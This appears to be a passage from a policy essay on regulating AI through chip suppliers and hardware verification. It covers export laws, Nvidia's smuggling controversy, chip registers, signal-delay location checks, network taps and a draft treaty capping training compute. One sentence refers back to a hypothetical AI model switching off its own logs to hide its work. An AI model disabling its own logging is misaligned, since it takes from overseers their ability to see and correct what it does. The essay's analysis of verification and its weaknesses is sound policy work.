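The June text limits how useful the act could be for AI safety. It doesn't direct the secretary to apply any of its requirements to chips inside the United States, or to require a remote off switch. The secretary may keep a register of exported chips and their users but doesn't have to. A legislature that wanted to enforce a compute cap would need a compulsory register of chips within its own borders.

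### Vague words in supplier laws

The duties on suppliers concern physical chips, but lawmakers have again left important terms vague. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, points out that the act requires on-site audits only to be "periodic". An exporter could comply with one visit every January, announced weeks ahead, which would give a smuggler time to fill empty racks with borrowed chips. Rehman wants random or very short-notice inspections, as in nuclear verification.

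BIS could fix this in its regulations with ordinary statistics. If 5% of a large data center's chips are missing, an inspector who checks 60 serial numbers at random has a chance of

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

of finding at least one gap. A requirement for two unannounced visits a year, with 60 randomly chosen chips at each, would tell everyone what an audit is.

Between March and June, the drafters loosened other parts of the act. The March text, which Rehman quotes, required the mechanisms to work "to the maximum extent practicable" and the final rule to include a duty to report failures. Under the June text, the mechanisms only had to be consistent with the secretary's own recommendations, and the rule "may include" a duty to report.

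The GAIN AI Act of 2025 had a similar weakness. Before selling advanced chips to a country of concern, a company would have had to offer them to American buyers and certify that it had no backlog of American orders. A backlog meant that it couldn't fill an order within "commercially standard production and delivery lead times" (quoted in Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence*, 2025). If a chip maker quotes 60 weeks for a new product and its rivals quote 40, an American customer who has waited 50 weeks is part of a backlog by the rivals' standard but not by the company's own. The company would also have had to certify that it could not "reasonably foresee" a backlog in the next 12 months, which officials would judge after they knew whether one had occurred.

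Congress dropped the act from last year's defense bill after Nvidia lobbied against it. The act would have influenced chip supply within the United States by giving American developers priority, but it set no safety condition, so it would probably have sped up frontier AI development.

### Making supply depend on safety

A law could instead let a developer buy or use large numbers of chips only while it complies with safety rules. American law already treats dangerous pathogens this way. A laboratory may send anthrax only to a facility registered with the government, and only after officials approve the transfer. The sender doesn't have to judge whether the other laboratory is safe, because inspectors have done that.

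Foster is planning a bill that would be the closest equivalent for chips. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the bill, due next year, would require licenses to operate advanced processors and require each chip to verify its license before connecting. Reuters described an earlier version that would have stopped chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls. If Congress applied such licenses domestically, an agency could refuse to renew the licenses of a developer that failed a safety review. The chip maker would have to build the mechanism but would not need to know anything about the developer's models.

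The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came close to conditional supply abroad. Foreign data center operators could obtain a general authorization to receive chips if they met requirements on security, access and reporting. Companies with the broadest authorization also had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). These conditions protected chips and model weights from rivals and did not concern what a model might do. The next administration never enforced the rule, and BIS formally rescinded it in November.

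Other proposals go further. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would allow clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips only in facilities that inspectors monitor. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill in 2024 that would have required reports on sales of high-performance AI chips and given an administrator emergency powers, including over hardware. The Defense Production Act already lets the president allocate scarce materials for national defense. Presidents have used it to direct supplies where they were needed, but using it to cut off supplies to an American company for being unsafe would invite a lawsuit under *West Virginia v. EPA*.

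Courts could also hold suppliers liable for harm their customers cause. Under the doctrine of negligent entrustment, a seller can be liable for giving a dangerous object to someone it has reason to know will misuse it. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), Florida's Supreme Court allowed a claim against a store that had sold a rifle to a drunk man, who then shot his former girlfriend. The doctrine is harder to apply to chip makers because a salesperson can't see that a developer's monitoring is poor the way a clerk can see that a customer is drunk. In 2025 the US Supreme Court also rejected a suit by Mexico against American gun makers because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the companies aided illegal sales by continuing to supply dealers who broke the law. A plaintiff would have a better case if a regulator had publicly suspended a developer and the supplier kept delivering to it.

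| Duty | What the supplier has to know |
|---|---|
| Sell only to buyers with a license | Whether the license is valid |
| Report large sales and rentals | Who the customer is and how many chips it received |
| Cut off a customer on an official order | Which chips the customer is using |
| Pay for harm by a customer it should have refused | Whether the customer's safety work is good enough |

Only the duty in the last row requires the supplier to apply a vague safety standard itself. The other duties leave that decision to an agency and give the supplier a task it can do reliably.

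### What Nvidia knew, and when

Nvidia's case shows that a chip seller may know little about where its chips end up, or may choose not to find out. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he regretfully believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips. He said the diversion was happening far down the supply chain, with "our customer's customer's customer", according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*.

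The senators focused on Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company under US investigation for alleged smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. Huang resigned on November 12 after reports of his relationship with a Megaspeed executive, and returned 11 days later. He testified that he did not believe the company was diverting chips. But Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, which Huang said he learned only later.

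Whether Nvidia broke the law may depend on the meaning of "knowledge". Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that in export rules, the word includes awareness of a high probability that something is true. Deliberately avoiding the facts also counts as knowledge. The new remote-access rule makes that easier to prove, because it treats a data center's refusal to identify its customers as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve. A safety law could borrow this approach. A cloud company that rents out 50,000 chips without asking for the customer's license should not be able to plead ignorance.

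In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account.

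On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require some specialized AI cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying which chips they have and where. CBS News reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 processors. At the hearing Huang said that the government sets policy and Nvidia's responsibility is to "comply fully" (Global Times, *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy*, 2026). The company had campaigned against the GAIN AI Act a year earlier, and it took this more cooperative position only when Congress was about to act.

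### Objections to regulating through suppliers

A chip's location reveals little about its use. CSIS gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. Suppliers would face the same problem in enforcing safety rules. If a model were switching off its own logs, as in the earlier hypothetical, the cloud provider would see only that its chips were busy. A supplier also couldn't enforce a waiting period, because that depends on which model is doing the research. Suppliers could help much more with compute shares and caps, because for those the regulator mainly needs an accurate total. Finding out what the chips are computing would require technical measures on the hardware itself.

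Some AI companies design their own chips, including Google, which trains its Gemini models on them. A duty triggered by a sale by Nvidia would therefore miss one of the leading developers. Google still needs a manufacturer, so a law could require TSMC to report deliveries to every designer of advanced AI chips. The Chip Security Act doesn't require this because it excludes companies that only manufacture chips. However, the November export rule already requires manufacturers to check the identity of the chip designers they supply.

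A duty on new sales would not cover chips that customers already own. This gap would shrink quickly for a developer whose compute grows fourfold a year, because the chips it has today would make up a quarter of its compute after one year and a sixteenth after two. But if self-improvement makes existing chips far more productive, a company may not need many new ones. The remote-access rule avoids the problem by requiring a license when the use of an installed chip changes, and a domestic law could do the same.

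Buyers may also turn to foreign chip makers. Nvidia and its competitor AMD have long argued that export controls speed up China's efforts to build its own chip industry. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against the chip bills, because a ban gives the Chinese company Huawei a protected home market. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), Amodei concludes instead that selling to China would boost the country's chip industry. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says tracking chips would let Washington allow more exports to friendly countries, because it could tell whether the chips stayed there.

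This objection is weaker against a safety rule for buyers in the United States. American companies have few foreign alternatives, and BIS warned in 2025 guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" export law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). A developer could still move its data centers abroad, so a domestic rule would need a matching export rule.

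The most serious objection is that private companies would decide which of their customers are safe. Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon and Google have large stakes in Anthropic. Both, like Microsoft, also rent chips to AI companies and develop their own models. A cloud company with discretion to refuse an "unsafe" customer could use it against a rival, or overlook the faults of a company it partly owns. Suppliers also profit from selling more computing power. Parekh notes that a compute cap would directly reduce chip demand, while capability thresholds would not, so chip makers have a reason to enforce a cap weakly.

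Laws that rely on sellers to identify and report suspicious sales can fail, as they did with American drug wholesalers. Since the 1970s, federal rules have required wholesalers to report "suspicious" orders, including those of unusual size or frequency. During the opioid epidemic, wholesalers shipped enormous quantities of painkillers to small-town pharmacies and failed to report many of the orders. One of the largest, McKesson, paid $150 million in 2017 to settle federal claims over such failures. An AI law could reduce this risk by requiring suppliers to report every sale or rental above a fixed number of chips, so that they would not have to judge which orders are suspicious.

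## Using chips to verify limits on AI training

A supplier's records show who has the chips, but enforcing a limit on AI training also requires knowing what the chips are doing. Engineers have proposed verification methods ranging from comparing serial numbers with a list to rewiring a data center so that it can serve customers but can't easily train a large model. Methods that reveal more usually require more access to the data center, and most of them are less ready for use.

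A regulator may need few hardware checks to enforce limits within its own country. The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors and government penalties are enough to enforce its proposed limits on American companies. Compliance is harder to verify in a foreign country because its government can order companies to cheat and tamper with equipment before anyone installs it. Most hardware checks are therefore meant for an agreement between the United States and China.

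### Counting chips and locating them

A chip register lists the type, serial number and location of each AI chip, and inspectors compare the list with the chips they find in the racks. Chip makers wouldn't have to build anything new, so a government could start now. A register can't show what a chip is computing or whether undeclared chips exist.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty relies on such a register. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who drafted it, write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that intelligence agencies can probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

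Signal-delay checks, one of the options in the Chip Security Act, can test part of the register remotely. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal travels faster, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip's distance from the server is at most

300 × t ÷ 2 = 150 × t kilometers.

A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. Light travels about a third slower in optical fiber, but a law should not assume that the messages travel by fiber, because smugglers could relay them by radio. The round trip between Singapore and Shanghai takes at least 38 milliseconds by fiber but only about 25 by radio. If a regulator assumed that the messages traveled by fiber, they would take a 30-millisecond reply as proof that a chip was within 3,000 km of Singapore, when it could be in Shanghai.

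The time a chip takes to sign its reply also limits how precisely the check can locate it. If signing takes 4 milliseconds, the check can at best show that the chip is within 600 km of the server, even when the chip is right next to it. This is enough to distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in Shanghai, but not from one in a data center just across the Malaysian border.

To check a chip's location by timing its contact with servers, the maker has to give each chip a secret key that is hard to copy, and someone has to run the servers. Nvidia's software already estimates location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Wccftech reports that the software indicates the country where a chip is operating. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 as an optional tool for keeping data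 centers running, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted that its being optional might limit its use against smugglers. Nvidia's new requirement for some foreign cloud providers only partly solves that problem.

### Recording how much a chip computes

To enforce a cap in FLOP, inspectors need a count of operations. A chipmaker could build a counter into each chip and have the chip sign the reading. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, and its division between training and inference, among the things inspectors can verify today or in the near future. But a chip's owner can attack its counter. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that on-chip mechanisms able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, while weaker versions could be ready in months.

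Electricity use already gives a rough upper limit. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and performs at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule. A gigawatt-hour is 3.6 × 10^12 joules, so it pays for at most

(1.4 × 10^12) × (3.6 × 10^12) ≈ 5 × 10^24 operations.

If a site's H100s used one gigawatt-hour of electricity, they can't have trained a model with 10^26 operations, even at the chip's faster 8-bit speed. Fifty gigawatt-hours could be enough for that training run, but the energy might instead have gone to answering customers' questions.

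To tell these apart, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a copy of the model in their memory. Inspectors could later compare some of the copies with the developer's record of a declared training run. Some work would still be hard to classify. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and the developer trains it on the results. Producing the answers is technically inference, but its purpose is training, so a law on compute shares would have to specify which of the two it counts as.

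### Monitoring the network

Another method checks a data center's work without giving its data to the inspecting country. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) proposes attaching devices called taps to the data center's network cables. The taps calculate a hash of the traffic, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspecting country receives only the hashes, and the owner stores the data.

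*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. Later, inspectors pick records at random. The owner loads those records into a computer with no outside connection, which checks them against the hashes and can rerun the work. The computer reports only what both sides agreed to disclose, for example that an approved model was answering a customer.

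Inspectors can learn a lot from a small sample. If they check one record in a million and the owner has falsified n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − 10^−6)^n,

which reaches 95% at about 3 million false records. In a data center that handles a billion requests a day, that is 0.3% of one day's traffic. Detection doesn't have to be certain, because cheating stops paying once the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the cost of getting caught, exceeds the expected gain.

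Cankaya points out that a stray cosmic ray or a software error could also cause a mismatch, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove cheating. The agreement will soon collapse if every error counts as a violation, but the taps won't deter anyone if the owner can always blame a malfunction. The treaty would need a procedure that requires increasing disclosure until both sides can tell an error from a deception.

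This would not require chip makers to change their chips. Cankaya wants a system that operators can add to existing data centers within weeks or months, for less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Guards, cameras or sensors would have to protect it from tampering. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists open engineering questions, including whether a light signal needs amplifying after a tap splits it and whether factories could produce enough taps in time. The method still needs demonstrations and pilots, and few people are working on it. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop on verification tools for international AI agreements that drew about 40 people.

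### Data centers that can serve users but not train

With current methods, the chips in a large training run constantly exchange updates to the model, while chips that answer text requests send much less data. An operator could therefore hinder training by removing the fast network between racks and limiting the ordinary one.

Suppose each rack may send 10 megabytes a second. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so one full update takes

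10^12 ÷ 10^7 = 100,000 seconds,

or about 28 hours. The same connection can carry 2,500 text answers of 4 kilobytes each every second. Services that send more data, such as video generation, might need a higher limit, which would make training easier too.

Developers could get around the limit by compressing the updates and sending them less often. With 100-fold compression, each update would take 17 minutes to send. Racks that trained separately for an hour between updates would lose less than a quarter of their time to sending them, if the model still learned well. That is a big assumption, because the largest successful decentralized training run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

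Regular memory wipes could stop racks from accumulating changes to a model between updates, but this technology isn't ready either. In a first test, the engineering company Amodo Design needed about a day to wipe one rack and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. The AI Futures Project wants the technology prepared in advance, because without it each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips while they set up an agreement.

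Rewiring also doesn't control what existing models do. A data center that can only run models could still run thousands of AI agents that design better training methods, which is what worries people about recursive self-improvement.

### Which legal limits the tools could support

| Legal limit | What hardware could show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on total compute | How many declared chips there are and the most they could have computed | Undeclared chips |
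| Compute share | The total, and perhaps the split between training and inference | Whether the customers are real and what counts as safety research |
| Waiting period | With taps, which model ran and when | Whether its work counts as capability research |
| Capability threshold | That evaluators tested the model the company actually runs | What the model can do |
| Reasonable care | Records that a court could use as evidence | Whether the precautions were good enough |

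Cankaya expects that measuring only total training compute, or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to catch a government that secretly cheats. Those measurements may be enough for a domestic compute cap, where auditors also work inside the company. All these tools concern large data centers. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

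### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues' draft is the most complete attempt to turn such measurements into law. It limits training compute as a proxy for capability, which nobody can confidently predict before training a model.

| Kind of training | Operations | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | More than 10^22 | Needs approval and monitoring | About a week |
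| Further training of a model made before the agreement | More than 10^23 | Banned | About 10 weeks |
| New model | More than 10^24 | Banned | About 2 years |

The times assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of full speed. The draft requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility because anyone who stayed below that limit would need about two years to reach the banned level. Few hobbyists would own 16 of these chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would have 120 days to register and consolidate clusters above the limit. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

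For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the developer would submit its code, data and planned compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the code could use only techniques from an approved list. An American company would therefore need a Chinese official's written approval to train a model with a hundredth of the compute at which California's law starts to apply.

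The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Proving that a system meets this definition would be nearly as hard as proving that it meets the one in Sanders's bill. But the draft also presumes that any unauthorized development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore have to prove only the number of operations, and the vague definition would matter much less.

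The agreement would monitor AI chips from the factory until they reach a declared facility. Inspectors would follow the production of processors and their high-bandwidth memory, then testing, packaging and assembly. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues consider this monitoring feasible because TSMC makes most of the advanced processors, two or three companies dominate memory production, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. China's own supply chain complicates the monitoring.

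Like other compute thresholds, these limits would weaken as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, after three years an unmonitored developer could use less than one H100 to do what takes 16 today. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, research on training outside monitored facilities, and research on faster AI chips. A technical body would decide whether each restricted activity is monitored or banned.

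The draft's restrictions on research bring back the vague wording that the numerical limits were meant to avoid. They cover methods that would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligence, which no chip can measure. Governments would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence about the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. In the United States, a ban on publishing such research would also face a free speech challenge. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

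Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the draft agreement could concentrate on training because existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much just by running. That assumption now looks outdated, since METR has attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the company's own use of AI. An agreement signed now would probably have to monitor inference as well, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder.

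### How the AI Futures Project's plan differs

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026, begins with similar controls. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move them into data centers that both countries can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the plan, says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare.

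Scher and colleagues would then halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. Under Plan A, companies would instead keep training larger models below a ceiling that both countries raise together, then pause in the mid-2030s with AI at about the level of top human experts. They would also have to publish their algorithms. The AI Futures Project expects this to discourage research, because a company couldn't keep a discovery to itself.

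The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains how governments would see all the compute but has no procedure for deciding what to do with it. The draft agreement does better because it has a clear procedure for tightening thresholds. Its technical director could tighten a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either country could therefore let a threshold go out of date by refusing to approve a change.

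In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects more broadly that being able to see what everyone is doing doesn't make a deal politically possible. Plan A itself estimates a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If the draft agreement faced the same risk each decade, it would have about a 27% chance of surviving intact for 20 years.

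### Chip trade as a lever

China has far less AI compute than the United States, so Washington could offer to sell it advanced chips in return for monitoring. China could use the chips only in data centers that both countries inspect, and Washington could stop deliveries if China blocked the inspections. The draft agreement includes a similar incentive, since members could normally buy AI chips from each other but sales to other countries would normally be refused.

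Stopping chip deliveries is a serious threat while the leading developers' compute grows fourfold a year, because a country without new chips would quickly fall behind.

But the United States could not take back chips it had already delivered. If China quadrupled its compute under such a deal and then expelled the inspectors, the American lead would shrink by about six and a half months, based on the Institute for Progress's figures. A remote off switch would reduce that risk, but China might not accept it. In July 2025, its regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

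Access to US chips will also become a weaker incentive as Chinese companies make better chips of their own. If Congress passes the AI Overwatch Act, a president may be unable to offer Blackwell-class chips at first.

### Better algorithms and scattered chips

Chip limits become weaker as algorithms improve, and neither plan includes a fully convincing solution. A research ban is hard to verify, and publishing algorithms also makes them available to secret projects. Gundlach and colleagues found that some efficiency gains grow with the size of the training run, which is somewhat reassuring because a small hidden developer would then see smaller gains than the average estimates.

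Training on ordinary devices looks like a smaller problem. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, and no government could organize that in secret.

Undeclared AI chips are more serious. Plan A's authors expect the two countries to locate 98.5% of existing chips. Suppose a country has the equivalent of 5 million H100s and hides 1.5% of them, or 75,000. At 40% of full speed, these perform

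75,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^19 operations a second.

The undetected 1.5% of chips would reach the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 in about nine hours, and 10^26 in 39 days. Finding 98.5% of the chips would therefore not be enough to enforce the agreement's limit. It might still be enough for Plan A, which calculates that a hidden project of this relative size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

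### Secrets, security flaws and off switches

Companies and governments also worry that inspectors could steal what they inspect. Suppose the isolated computer that reruns the work can secretly leak 1,000 bits a second. Leaking a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would take about 250 years, but leaking a one-page, 3,000-character description of a new training method would take 24 seconds. Limiting the connection's speed protects the model much better than it protects ideas, so inspectors would also need to control who can receive any signal from the computer.

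The monitoring equipment may itself have security flaws. Cankaya proposes that separately made devices calculate the same hashes and compare the results, so that neither country has to trust the other's chips. An attacker could still practice in secret on a copy of the system, but to stay hidden, they would have to defeat every layer at once and forge plausible records.

Governments could also abuse the controls. Astral Codex Ten compares chip registers and inspections with American rules for addictive medicines, which burden manufacturers and pharmacies without creating a surveillance state. The comparison is fair for a register, since it would affect data centers and not people's laptops.

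Plan A's off switch would eventually let either the United States or China halt work in the monitored data centers at any time. The comparison with pharmacies doesn't cover this, because no foreign government can close American pharmacies. By 2040, hospitals and banks might depend on those data centers, and either country could threaten to shut the centers down in an unrelated dispute. Requiring both governments to approve a shutdown would prevent that, but it would also let a country that broke the agreement block a shutdown meant to punish it.
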